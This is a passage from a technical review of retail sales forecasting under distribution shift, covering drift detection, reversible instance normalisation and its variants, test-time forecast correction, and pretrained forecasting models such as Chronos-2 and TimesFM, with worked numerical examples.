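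Alam and colleagues created all the drifts in the test artificially, by altering the sales of a random 20% of products from day 1,800 of the M5 data. The changes included weaker holiday sales, a steady decline, a sudden 20% fall, a tripling of the variation and a disturbance limited to some regions. The system detected 97.8% of the drifts, taking 4.2 days on average, and had a false positive rate of 3.2%.

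The average detection time of 4.2 days is hard to reconcile with the voting rule, which requires three of the four detectors to agree. Any three include the error monitor or the statistical tests, so the system cannot respond before the faster of these two, and on their own they took 12 and 6 days. The 4.2-day average is possible only if they were fast on different drifts or had more sensitive settings within the combined system.

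The forecasts were also surprisingly accurate. The reported average error is 1.31 units, or 4.8% of sales, which implies average sales of about 27 units. At that level, Poisson variation alone would cause an error of about 15%. The model may have had information about the days it was forecasting, or the errors may have been measured against smoothed sales. Either would make drift much easier to detect than in ordinary product sales. For a product that sells one unit a day, a 20% fall lowers expected sales over four days from 4 units to 3.2, but the standard deviation is about 2, so no detector could reliably detect the fall in time.

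Even if an alarm detects a change immediately, the retailer has little new data for refitting. Four days after daily sales fall from 100 units to 80, the shortest training window still includes 26 days from before the change, so its average is 97. Refitting would barely help a model that forecasts an average, so the retailer would need to wait or correct the level directly.

Alam and colleagues estimate that the drifts would raise yearly inventory costs from $10.2 million to $14.3 million, and that their system would reduce them to $10.6 million for $9,600 of computing. They report a return of up to 417 times that cost, although these figures give 384. They compare their system with leaving the drift uncorrected, and report no test of monthly refits, which might have avoided much of the same loss.

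### Schedules, detectors and false alarms

Promotions and seasons can trigger an alarm even when the model needs no refit. Suppose a CUSUM chart adds each week's error (actual sales minus forecast) after subtracting 10 units, never falls below zero and raises an alarm at 60. A lasting rise of 20 units above the forecasts takes six weeks to set it off. A single promotion that nobody entered in the data, with 80 extra units, sets it off at once. (A chart of this kind also misses falling sales unless the analyst adds a second sum with the signs reversed.)

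Tests on the inputs have a different problem because they can raise alarms about shifts that do not harm the forecasts. If a shop starts running promotions on three days in ten instead of one, the population stability index, one of the measures in DriftGuard, is 0.27. Many analysts treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift. Yet if each promotion works as well as before, this is pure covariate shift, and the old model may still forecast correctly. Comparing December's inputs with October's would raise similar alarms every year. Alam and colleagues' 113 days of altered sales ran from January to April, so they did not include Thanksgiving or Christmas.

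A low false alarm rate also produces many false alarms in a large chain. Alam and colleagues equate their 3.2% false alarm rate with about one unnecessary refit a month, which suggests that they check for drift daily. If that rate applies to each series, a chain with M5's 30,490 series would get almost 1,000 false alarms a day. Each model would be due for a refit about once a month even without drift, as often as under the monthly schedule that drift detection was meant to improve on. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common drift is. If 1% of products drifted instead of 20%, about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

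Liu and colleagues avoid explicit detectors for this reason, while Zanotti suggests refits triggered by large errors as a topic for future work. On present evidence, monthly refitting is the safer default for a global model whose inputs include recent sales. It needs no thresholds, and the next refit comes at most a month after a lasting change. A detector is more useful in addition to this schedule, applied to the errors of whole stores or departments, where noise is less likely to hide a change. Planners can check an alarm against the promotion records and the same weeks of the previous year before refitting.

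None of these studies compared the two approaches on real changes in sales. A fair test would give both the same number of refits over at least a full year and measure errors for store totals as well as single products.

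## Rescaling each input window: reversible instance normalisation

Refitting and reweighting change a model's parameters after sales have shifted. Many neural forecasters also rescale the recent sales that the model receives, which takes less computation and leaves the parameters unchanged. The inputs then stay in the same range whether a store sells 100 units or 1,000. *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, RevIN. The paper had 1,322 citations by 2026, according to *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026), which tested RevIN's parts one at a time.

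### From sales to standard units and back

RevIN takes the window of the last L values, $x_1$ to $x_L$, and calculates their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

The network receives the rescaled values $\tilde{x}_i$ and produces an output $\tilde{y}$ in the same units. RevIN then reverses both steps to get the forecast:

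$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{y} = \mu + \sigma\,\tilde{y}$$

Store A's last three months of training sales are 200, 210 and 220. Their mean is 210 and their standard deviation 8.16, so the inputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A network that continues the line outputs 2.45, and 210 + 8.16 × 2.45 = 230, the correct forecast for month 13. The network need never have seen sales of 230, because all of A's earlier windows had the same rescaled values:

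| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Inputs | Output | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A, months 1 to 3: 110, 120, 130 | 120 | 8.16 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 2.45 | 140 |
| Store A, months 10 to 12: 200, 210, 220 | 210 | 8.16 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 2.45 | 230 |
| Store B, months 10 to 12: 130, 120, 110 | 120 | 8.16 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | −2.45 | 100 |
| A store ten times the size of A: 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 | 2,100 | 81.6 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 2.45 | 2,300 |

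For the first three rows, it is enough to subtract the window's mean, as Martínez and Frías did for regression trees, or to use differencing. The last row also needs the division, because without it the inputs would be −100, 0 and 100, far outside anything in the histories of A and B.

Berthelier and colleagues divide by L − 1 instead of L when they calculate the variance. A's standard deviation is then 10 and the right output is 2, but the forecast is still 230.

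### What rescaling cannot repair

RevIN removes one kind of covariate shift, a change in the mean and spread of the input windows, but concept drift can remain. For example, if promotions have become less effective, a window of ordinary weeks contains no evidence of the change, so a model that relies on recent sales, with or without RevIN, forecasts too high for the next promotion.

The rescaling can help once the weaker promotion is in the window. Sales of 100, 100, 100 and 150 have the same rescaled values as 100, 100, 100 and 120, and an output of 1.73 converts back to 150 for the first window and 120 for the second. But this works only because each window contains exactly one promotion. A longer window with one old promotion and one new one would give a forecast between the two promotions' sales levels. A changed response to price causes the same difficulty, since a window with a constant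 price contains no information about that response.

A trend that turns within the forecast period also defeats the method, as it defeats any other extrapolation.

The absolute level of sales can carry information that rescaling removes. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that rises and then saturates. A retail equivalent is a bakery whose oven limits it to 225 loaves. After sales of 110, 120 and 130, the right forecast is 140, but after 200, 210 and 220, it is 225. The two windows are identical after rescaling, so the network must give both the same output. If it learns the average of the two correct outputs, its forecasts are 137.5 and 227.5 once the scaling is reversed, and the second is more than the bakery can make.

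Slow-selling products cause a more basic problem. If a product sold nothing during the window, its standard deviation is zero and the division fails, so implementations add a small constant to the variance. With a constant of 0.00001, the network would have to output 316 to forecast a single sale for such a window, so in practice the forecast stays near zero. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows from their data because the rescaled values exploded, but a retailer needs forecasts for these products too. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, about 6% of 28-day windows contain no sales when a product averages one unit every ten days, and about 25% when it averages one every twenty days.

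Extreme values distort the scale in the other direction. If a product sells about 100 units on 27 days and 1,000 on one promotion day, the standard deviation is 167, and a difference of 10 units between Monday and Tuesday shrinks to 0.06 after rescaling. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) reports that ordinary RevIN failed on data with extreme outliers, but a version using more robust statistics did not.

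### The early gains

RevIN greatly reduced forecast error in some early tests. *Non-stationary Transformers* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added it to a Transformer, a neural network that calculates how relevant each time step is to every other. The average squared error fell from 1.425 to 0.567 on exchange rates, the least stationary of the three series, and from 0.277 to 0.197 on electricity consumption. On road traffic, the most stationary, it fell only from 0.665 to 0.643.

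RevIN's large gain on exchange rates came partly from a weak baseline. In later tests in *Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), DLinear, a simple linear network, had an average error of 0.396 on the same data without RevIN, though it used a longer window. Simple models also benefited from RevIN. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that a linear model with RevIN beat most deep networks on the standard datasets. By the end of 2024, almost all new models included RevIN, according to *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024).

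### Non-stationary Transformers: returning the level to the network

Liu, Wu and colleagues noticed that Transformers with rescaled inputs produced forecasts that were smoother and more stationary than the actual series, a problem they called over-stationarisation. Rescaling had made windows with different levels and spreads indistinguishable, so the network gave time steps the same attention weights in each.

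Their remedy keeps the rescaling but changes the attention calculation. A Transformer multiplies two matrices computed from the window, the queries Q and the keys K, to score how relevant the time steps are to each other. If the earlier layers are linear, dividing the window by σ divides both matrices by σ, so the scores shrink by σ². The modified calculation restores what was lost:

$$\text{Softmax}\left(\frac{\tau\,Q'K'^{\top} + \mathbf{1}\Delta^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V'$$

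Q′, K′ and V′ come from the rescaled window, $d_k$ is their number of columns, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. The number τ replaces σ², and the vector Δ restores the influence of the mean. A small additional network learns to compute both from the original window. In the bakery example, the attention could then differ between a window near the limit and one far below it.

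Compared with rescaling alone, this remedy lowered the error by 19% on exchange rates and 34% on ETTm2, a dataset of temperatures and loads from Chinese electricity transformers. It lowered the error by only 2% on electricity consumption and traffic, and it works only in networks that use attention.

### Dish-TS: separate scales for the past and the future

RevIN converts its output back with the mean and spread of the past window, even if the forecast period has a different level. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dish-TS*, use one small network to choose the level $\varphi_b$ and scale $\xi_b$ for the inputs, and another to predict the level $\varphi_h$ and scale $\xi_h$ of the forecast period:

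$$\hat{y} = \varphi_h + \xi_h\, f\left(\frac{x-\varphi_b}{\xi_b}\right)$$

In the simplest version, each level is a weighted sum of the values in the window. For stores A and B, weights of −1, 0 and 2 give the true averages for months 13 to 15, which are −200 + 440 = 240 for A and −130 + 220 = 90 for B. The main forecaster then only has to predict the differences from those averages.

Good weights are hard to learn from forecast errors alone, so Fan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises the gap between $\varphi_h$ and the actual average of the forecast period. Without this term, errors rose quickly when the window and the forecast period were longer than 168 steps.

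Fan and colleagues report that Dish-TS's errors are on average more than 10% lower than RevIN's. Liu, Cheng and colleagues later tested both with a Transformer variant called FEDformer, and Dish-TS did worse than RevIN on seven of nine datasets. On exchange rates, its error was 0.704, compared with 0.474 for RevIN. The data preparation may explain part of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues used the original values, while Liu, Cheng and colleagues first subtracted each series' training mean, which made many values negative. The function that produces the levels in Dish-TS strongly shrinks negative results. Sales are never negative, so a retailer could avoid this problem by not subtracting the mean.

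### SAN: a new scale for every slice

A single mean poorly describes a long window in which sales rose throughout. SAN, the method of Liu, Cheng and colleagues, cuts the window into slices of equal length and rescales each with its own mean and standard deviation. A small network predicts the mean and standard deviation of each future slice, and SAN uses these to convert the main forecaster's output back into sales figures.

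Suppose a shop's average daily sales over the last four weeks were 100, 110, 120 and 130. RevIN would centre its forecasts for all of the next four weeks on 115. SAN's small network learns to predict how far each coming week's average will be from 115. If growth continues, the correct differences are 25, 35, 45 and 55. The main forecaster then only has to predict the pattern within each week. The small network first learns to predict the means and standard deviations, and its parameters then stay fixed while the main forecaster trains.

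With FEDformer, SAN's error was 37% lower than RevIN's on exchange rates and 12% lower on traffic, but 4% higher on weather, the most stationary dataset. With DLinear, traffic forecasts were slightly worse with SAN than without any window rescaling. *TimeAPN* (2026) reports lower errors than RevIN and all three successors, again mostly on weather and electricity data.

Dish-TS and SAN forecast the future level separately, which makes a trend easier to learn but doesn't help predict whether it will continue. For example, the Dish-TS weights that are exact for store A still forecast 240 if the store's growth stops at 220.

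### The 2026 re-examination

Berthelier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift:

- Temporal shift is a difference in input windows between the training and test periods, such as the rise in a store's sales over the years.
- Spatial shift is a difference in input windows between series. A model trained on city shops might have to forecast for a village shop.
- Conditional shift is a difference in what follows the same window. Two shops with identical recent sales have different futures if a competitor is about to open beside one of them.

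Temporal and spatial shift are forms of covariate shift, and conditional shift is concept drift.

They trained PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments, on electricity, solar power and traffic data. They tested it on later dates, using both series that had appeared in training and new ones. They compared RevIN with standard normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the training data. They also varied whether the training loss measured errors in original or rescaled units. The table gives the mean squared error for the series used in training, the case closest to a retailer forecasting for its existing shops. The model forecasts 24 steps from the previous 168. Errors are comparable only within a row.

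| Data | No normalisation | Standard normalisation | RevIN, loss in original units | RevIN, loss in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 349.83 | 20.56 | 8.52 | 4.91 |
| Solar power | 3.05 | 2.30 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Traffic | 15.74 | 6.96 | 8.10 | 8.07 |

The first column overstates RevIN's benefit, because the network without normalisation had not converged in the electricity example that Berthelier and colleagues show. Compared with standard normalisation, RevIN was much better on electricity and solar power but 16% worse on traffic. Its advantage was far larger for electricity users absent from training, with an error of 0.59 compared with 23.55.

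Kim and colleagues' original design included two learned parameters, α and β, which proved redundant. They turn the inputs into α(x − μ)/σ + β before the network, and this scaling and shift are reversed on its output. Including them changed no error in the table by more than 0.01. Liu, Wu and colleagues had also found that RevIN worked equally well without them.

The choice of loss mattered more, at least on the electricity data, where measuring errors in rescaled units cut the final error by 42%. Berthelier and colleagues suspect that this loss helps because it gives large and small series equal weight. An error of 10 units counts as 1.22 for store A but 0.12 for the store ten times its size. That could be a disadvantage for a retailer that mainly needs accurate totals, since large stores contribute most of the error in a total.

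Berthelier and colleagues explain the traffic result by noting that RevIN increased a measure of the distance between training and test windows from 0.32 to 0.92. But standard normalisation increased it to 1.39 and still gave better forecasts than RevIN, and the measure depends on the units of the data. The loss of each window's level may explain the result better. These data record the share of time that vehicles occupy a stretch of road, which cannot exceed 100%, so a busy road, like the bakery near its limit, has less room for a further rise.

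They also tested whether RevIN could handle conditional shift. As they understand it, the original design assumes a constant relation between the past window and the forecast period. They measure part of this relation by the change in the mean, in units of the window's standard deviation:

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_{\text{future}}-\mu_{\text{past}}}{\sigma_{\text{past}}}$$

For three-month windows, δ is 3.67 for store A and −3.67 for store B, so no single value suits both. Giving each group of series its own output parameters lowered the error by 15% on artificial data with one rising group and one falling group. This failed on real data, where δ changed over time even for a single electricity user.

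### Correcting forecasts as sales arrive

Another approach, called test-time adaptation, keeps a trained network fixed and adjusts its forecasts while it is in use. This approach is easy to test unfairly, because the full outcome of a 28-day forecast is not known until 28 days later. A corrector that learns from the full outcome one day after the forecast is using sales that have not happened yet.

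Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, built a corrector that respects this delay. For each step h of the forecast period, it calculates

$$\tilde{y}_h = w_1\hat{y}_h + w_2 + w_3\,(y_{\text{last}}-\bar{y}) + w_4\,(y_h^{\text{season}}-\bar{y})$$

where $\hat{y}_h$ is the network's forecast, $y_{\text{last}}$ is the latest known value, $y_h^{\text{season}}$ is the value from the same point in the last season, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over the most recent day. The first two terms have the same form as the regression that Pavlyshenko fitted once on a validation set, but here the coefficients keep changing. They start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the forecast as it is.

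The corrector updates its coefficients by recursive least squares, a standard method that refines a regression with each new observation. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old errors. With a factor of 0.99, an error from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. Since the best factor differs between datasets, Fentazi and colleagues run six correctors with factors from 0.99 to 1 and take the median of the six corrected forecasts and the original. Choosing the corrector with the best recent scores worked badly on several datasets, because those scores were already out of date.

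If a forecast made at step s covers H steps, the corrector may learn from it only at step s + H or later. For example, a shop's forecast for 1 to 28 March can't affect the coefficients until the shop closes on 28 March, or until 31 March if sales records take three more days to arrive. Even the error for 1 March can't be used earlier, because the corrector learns only from completed forecasts. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes other methods, such as TAFAS, that also learn from the part of the forecast period that has already passed. This is equally fair as long as they use only the days already recorded.

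On the ETTm1 transformer data, the corrector reduced PatchTST's squared error from 1.138 to 0.644, and on the traffic data from 0.541 to 0.471. On ETTh2, which drifts strongly, it reduced the error from 6.796 to 1.706, but repeating the last value gave a lower error of 1.120. The errors before correction were unusually large because the networks had trained on only the first quarter of each series.

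Fentazi and colleagues also applied the delay rule to four published methods, using networks trained by the methods' own procedure. All four improved the forecasts on ETTm1. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent, and on each at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse. When they let simple correctors learn from outcomes that were not yet known, the apparent gains grew by up to 110%.

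*DBCM* (2026) reports more favourable results, with average error reductions of 6.2% for its own method and 4.1% for TAFAS. Its own method gained most on exchange rates, which Fentazi and colleagues did not test. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, avoid the delay by adjusting only a network's normalisation parameters, which requires no outcomes. This helped with artificial gradual drift, but aggressive versions could worsen forecasts of share prices and currencies.

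### How far the results apply to sales

None of these experiments used retail sales. Store and department totals are probably the sales series most similar to the data tested, because they are rarely zero and differ widely in level, as electricity users do. RevIN could help a network apply what it learns from shops of one size to shops of another, or forecast for a new shop after a few weeks of trading.

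The traffic result is a reason for caution about using RevIN for chains like Rossmann, where most stores had no clear trend. A simpler option is to divide each store's sales by its training average. This removes differences in size but keeps the information about whether sales are unusually high or low for that store. Berthelier and colleagues compared RevIN only with a single scale for all series, so their results do not show whether it would beat this option.

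Yearly seasons are another difficulty, because a retail window of a few weeks covers only a fraction of a year, whereas an hourly electricity window of 168 steps covers seven daily cycles. For the seller whose 12-week average in early January was 150, the window's standard deviation is 22.4, so the network must output −2.24 to forecast the true level of 100. An output near zero would give a forecast near 150, repeating the mistake of the 12-week average in the VN1 competition. To learn this, the network needs the date as an input and several Januaries in its training data. Berthelier and colleagues gave their networks only past values, without dates, prices or promotions.

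Correctors would also learn much more slowly from a shop's daily sales. ETTm1 has a reading every 15 minutes, so a 24-step forecast can be scored after six hours, and the test contained almost 49,000 steps. Daily sales provide only 365 steps a year. By the time a 28-day forecast can be scored, a retailer that refits its model monthly would already have used most of those sales to update the whole model.

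## Pretrained forecasting models on retail data

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network already trained on a large collection of time series, usually from many fields. A retailer supplies the recent sales of a store or product, and the network returns a forecast without further training. Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting. The parameters are the same for every user, so everything specific to one shop comes from the sales history it supplies, called the context.

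A pretrained model used without fine-tuning has no parameters fitted to the retailer's past sales, so none can go out of date when sales change. It also has no product label that ties a forecast to an old sales level. If its training collection is large, it can include trends that ended, which one retailer's history may lack. Suppose half of the rising series in the collection kept rising and half levelled off. The best forecasts for store A's months 13 to 15 are then 225, 230 and 235, halfway between the two outcomes. Their RMSE is 10.8 whether or not the growth continues, while full extrapolation has an RMSE of 0 if sales keep growing and 21.6 if they level off.

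But a retailer's sales can differ in distribution from the collection. If nine out of ten trends at this retailer continue, the expected squared error is 117 for the halfway forecasts and 47 for full extrapolation. This is still distribution shift, but between the collection and the retailer instead of between two periods at the same retailer.

### How Chronos-2 uses prices and promotions

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model from Amazon with 120 million parameters. Its training data includes 23 real datasets, mostly on electricity, weather, transport, web traffic and cloud computing, and none of them is labelled as retail. These datasets contain only single series, so the model learned how one series affects another entirely from artificial data. The developers generated series with random trends, seasons and noise, then linked them with random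 functions, some acting immediately and others after a delay.

The model first rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its context, much as RevIN does. It then applies one more step:

$$\tilde{x} = \sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine hardly changes small values but compresses large ones, much like a logarithm. For the product that sold about 100 units on 27 days and 1,000 on one promotion day, it reduces the promotion day's value from 5.2 to 2.35. This limits the influence of extreme days on training. The differences between ordinary days remain small, because sales are still divided by a standard deviation of 167.

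The model applies the same calculation to prices and promotions, scaling their planned future values by their past mean and standard deviation. If a shop runs promotions on one day in ten, a promotion day becomes 1.82 and an ordinary day −0.33. At three days in ten, the values are 1.21 and −0.62. These numbers do not measure how much a promotion raises sales, so the network has to estimate that from earlier promotions in the context.

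To do so, it cuts every series into patches of 16 time steps. It then alternates between time attention, which combines information from different patches of one series, and group attention, which combines the sales, price and promotion series at the same patch. For the forecast period, the input contains the planned prices and promotions, while sales are blank and marked as unknown. The network then produces 21 quantiles for every future day in one pass. Over long horizons, Moirai 2.0, another pretrained model, instead feeds its forecasts back in as inputs step by step, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026).

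This design can respond to some concept drift without a refit, because the network estimates the effect of promotions from the context. It responds faster when the network gives more weight to recent promotions. If the context contains 20 old promotions that raised sales by 50% and two new ones that raised them by 20%, weighting them all equally gives an expected rise of 47%. If the context contains no price changes, the forecast for a price cut depends on what the network learned from artificial series.

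Ansari and colleagues illustrate the use of such inputs with individual retail series. When a store closed for a long period, a column showing whether it was open let the model forecast the reopening with a narrow range. When they entered a permanent promotion, which had no precedent in the data, the forecast rose and its range became much wider. Both responses are sensible, but a few plotted examples do not establish how accurate such forecasts are in general. The model also does worse with fewer than about ten past observations, so new products remain difficult to forecast.

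### Accuracy against trees and exponential smoothing

Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with models trained separately for each of the 100 tasks in the benchmark fev-bench and refitted for every test period. Chronos-2 reduced the scaled error (MASE) by an average of 35.5% relative to the seasonal naive method, while CatBoost, the best tree model in the comparison, reduced it by 23.7%. Chronos-2's typical error was therefore about 15% lower than CatBoost's. Chronos-2 won 89% of its pairwise comparisons with other models, while a combination of exponential smoothing and two other statistical methods won 47%. An earlier version of the report, *Chronos-2* (2025), found that the model's lead over other pretrained models was particularly large on tasks with inputs such as promotions.

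Most of those tasks are unrelated to retail. The retail tasks listed in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) include weekly sales for Rossmann's 1,115 stores, forecast 13 weeks ahead from eight origins, and daily store sales for Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, forecast from ten origins. The daily M5 task has only one origin, and the M5 competition showed how misleading a single 28-day period can be.

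The choice of metric also matters because MASE is based on absolute errors, which are smallest on average when the forecast is the median. If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, the median is zero. Forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.5, while forecasting the true mean gives 0.61. A retailer that forecasts the median for each of 1,000 such products would predict no sales on a day when it can expect to sell 500 units.

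Iyer and Dabbeeru used M5's weighted error (WRMSSE) instead, which penalises such a bias in the totals. They tested several pretrained models, though not Chronos-2, on data from four retailers. Besides M5 and Favorita, these were Breakfast at the Frat, with weekly sales of 55 breakfast products, and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. The forecasts covered 28 days for daily data and eight weeks for weekly data, from four to six origins. The figures for Dominick's are averages calculated from the six published results:

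| Data | LightGBM | TimesFM with price and promotion plan | TimesFM, sales only | Chronos-Bolt | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 | 0.945 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.693 |
| Dominick's | 0.602 | 0.685 | 0.807 | 1.046 | 0.720 |

TimesFM is Google's pretrained model, and Chronos-Bolt is a predecessor of Chronos-2 that cannot use prices or promotions. Iyer and Dabbeeru used exponential smoothing to forecast every level of each hierarchy, tried several ways of making those forecasts add up, and reported the best result. LightGBM beat TimesFM everywhere except on the breakfast products, where the two were close. TimesFM beat exponential smoothing on three of the four datasets, but on the weekly data it did so clearly only when it had the plan.

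The plan helped most where promotions were frequent, reducing TimesFM's error by 30% on the breakfast products. TimesFM estimates this effect with a linear regression of sales on the planned inputs, fitted to the retailer's own history, rather than learning it from the context. The network forecasts the remainder. The regression coefficients can go out of date, as they can in any regression.

Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned LightGBM but ran the pretrained models as published. The tuning probably does not explain much of LightGBM's lead, because its tuned settings did worse than the original ones on five of the nine datasets in a later period that was kept out of the tuning decisions.

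The large gap on M5 seems to come mostly from the totals. When Iyer and Dabbeeru averaged LightGBM's forecasts with those of TimesFM, the error for single products in single stores fell from 0.858 to 0.839, so TimesFM must have added useful information at that level. Averaging the two reduced the product-level error on eight of the nine datasets. TimesFM's weak overall score on M5 could come from a small bias shared by many products. For store orders, a pretrained model may therefore be useful alongside an existing model, even where it would be a poor replacement for it.

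The limited context also became a problem over longer horizons. Iyer and Dabbeeru gave TimesFM the last 512 observations, which is less than a year and a half of daily sales, so most calendar dates appeared only once. For forecasts a year ahead on M5, its error using sales alone was 1.708, compared with 0.839 for LightGBM and 1.064 for repeating the previous year. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 observations, or about 22 years of daily sales. This removes the limit but does not guarantee a better forecast.

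Newer pretrained models have had mixed results. Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026, reads planned prices and promotions directly, but its error on one Dominick's category was 13.9, compared with 0.70 for LightGBM. Iyer and Dabbeeru used the mean as Timestral's forecast, and a few extreme upper quantiles had inflated that mean, so the median might have done much better. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested twelve pretrained models on sparse sales events in 26,427 Favorita series. Only two had a higher AUC than a simple reference that needs no training. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 scored slightly below the reference on AUC but beat it on a measure that gives more weight to the highest-ranked events.

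None of these tests isolates the benefit of using a model with no parameters fitted to old sales. A direct test would be to stop refitting LightGBM and compare its accuracy with a pretrained model's in each later month. Zanotti's results suggest the benefit would be small for single products on M5, though it could be larger for store totals.

A pretrained model also saves the time spent refitting. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in about 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. At that rate, forecasting M5's 30,490 product-store series would take about four minutes. Ansari and colleagues calculate that CatBoost took 50 times as long on their benchmark, including training and tuning.

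### Test months in the pretraining collection

A retailer using a pretrained model controls only the context. The developers fitted the parameters on data that may extend well past the forecast origin. The retailer can therefore split its own data correctly by time and still not test a forecast of the future.

This leakage is most direct when the collection contains the test series itself. M5 and Favorita have been public for years, so developers could easily include them. A network that had memorised store A's sales for months 13 to 15 would forecast 230, 240 and 250 without being any better at recognising trends in other shops.

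Related series from the same dates can also leak information. Suppose an analyst tests a model on sales from March 2020, and the model's pretraining data includes other retailers' sales from that spring. The model could have learned that a particular pattern in early March preceded a collapse in sales at one kind of shop and a surge at another. No forecaster had those examples at the time. Removing the analyst's own series from the pretraining data would not fix this.

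Chronos-2's design makes the second kind of leakage harder. The network receives each observation's position relative to the forecast origin, but no calendar date unless the user adds one, so it would have to recognise a period from the shape of the series. Its published list of real datasets also contains no store sales, although four of the datasets come from the M4 competition, whose series cover various fields.

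Ansari and colleagues used artificial data to train Chronos-2 on the links between series, partly because real datasets of this kind are scarce and would overlap with the benchmarks. They also trained a version on artificial data alone, which cannot contain any test months. On fev-bench, this version improved on the seasonal naive method by 32.9%, compared with 35.2% for the standard version at the same stage of training, so its error was about 3.5% higher. Leakage of test data can therefore explain at most a small part of Chronos-2's average accuracy, though the effect on a particular task could be larger.

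Training a model on artificial data does not prevent its developers from tuning it to the test benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues compared learning rates, patch sizes and data mixtures by their scores on the same three benchmarks they used to evaluate the final model. If those scores influenced their choices, the benchmarks also served as validation data, like the public leaderboard in a Kaggle contest. The choice of learning rate made little difference on fev-bench, with improvements ranging from 33.4% to 35.2%.

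Any leakage in Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests would have made the pretrained models look more accurate than they are, so it cannot explain why LightGBM usually beat them. It could, however, have inflated TimesFM's lead over exponential smoothing on Favorita.

A retailer can avoid the problem by testing on sales recorded after the developers finished collecting the training data. Chronos-2 was released in October 2025, so a test at the end of 2026 can use a full year of later sales, including a Christmas season. The retailer should use a fixed version of the model, because an updated version may have been trained on newer data. The dates matter even for private sales data, because keeping the data unpublished prevents only the first kind of leakage.

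### Fine-tuning on the retailer's past

Fine-tuning continues training the model on a retailer's own history. This can help the model account for local holidays, promotions and slow-selling products, but it also fits the parameters to past sales again. In store A's first year, sales kept rising after every window in which they rose. Fine-tuning on that year would push the halfway forecasts towards full extrapolation, which has twice their RMSE if the growth stops.

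Fine-tuning can help a lot when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome is stable. Ansari and colleagues forecast the flow of German rivers from rainfall and other weather data. Without fine-tuning, Chronos-2 explained 68% of the variation in a typical river. After fine-tuning on data from 1970 to 1999, it performed as well on data from 2000 as a specialised model that explained 90%. A river's response to rain probably changes more slowly than customers' response to a discount.

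*TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to fine-tune a pretrained forecasting model under distribution shift, using eight datasets on traffic, energy, weather, air quality and computing. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network to make the actual later values more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which the paper proposes, generates eight possible forecasts for each training window, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. The score rewards accuracy and a realistic amount of fluctuation, and a penalty keeps the network close to its pretrained version.

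They tested both on the last part of each dataset. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the datasets for a small version of Moirai-MoE, a pretrained model. The percentages show how much of the available training data they used. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Data | No fine-tuning | Supervised, 20% | Supervised, 100% | Reinforcement, 20% | Reinforcement, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
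| Seattle traffic | 4.19 | 2.61 | 2.42 | 2.19 | 2.03 |
| Texas electricity | 2.05 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| European electricity | 22.83 | 6.47 | 5.38 | 4.20 | 3.77 |
| Jena weather | 9.89 | 10.25 | 9.16 | 8.61 | 9.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the full history reduced the squared error on all eight datasets, by 1% to 76%, which suggests that it did not mainly tie the network to outdated patterns. Some of the reductions were so large partly because the small pretrained model forecast poorly before fine-tuning. With only 20% of the history, fine-tuning made the forecasts worse on the weather data. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 on three of the datasets, but they do not report its errors without fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether a stronger model gains as much.

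The weather results also show that fine-tuning on more history can increase a model's error. Under reinforcement fine-tuning, the squared error rose from 8.39 with 5% of the training data to 9.00 with all of it. Supervised fine-tuning produced a higher absolute error than no fine-tuning at every data size. A retailer should therefore include the model without fine-tuning in its time-ordered test and try several lengths of history.

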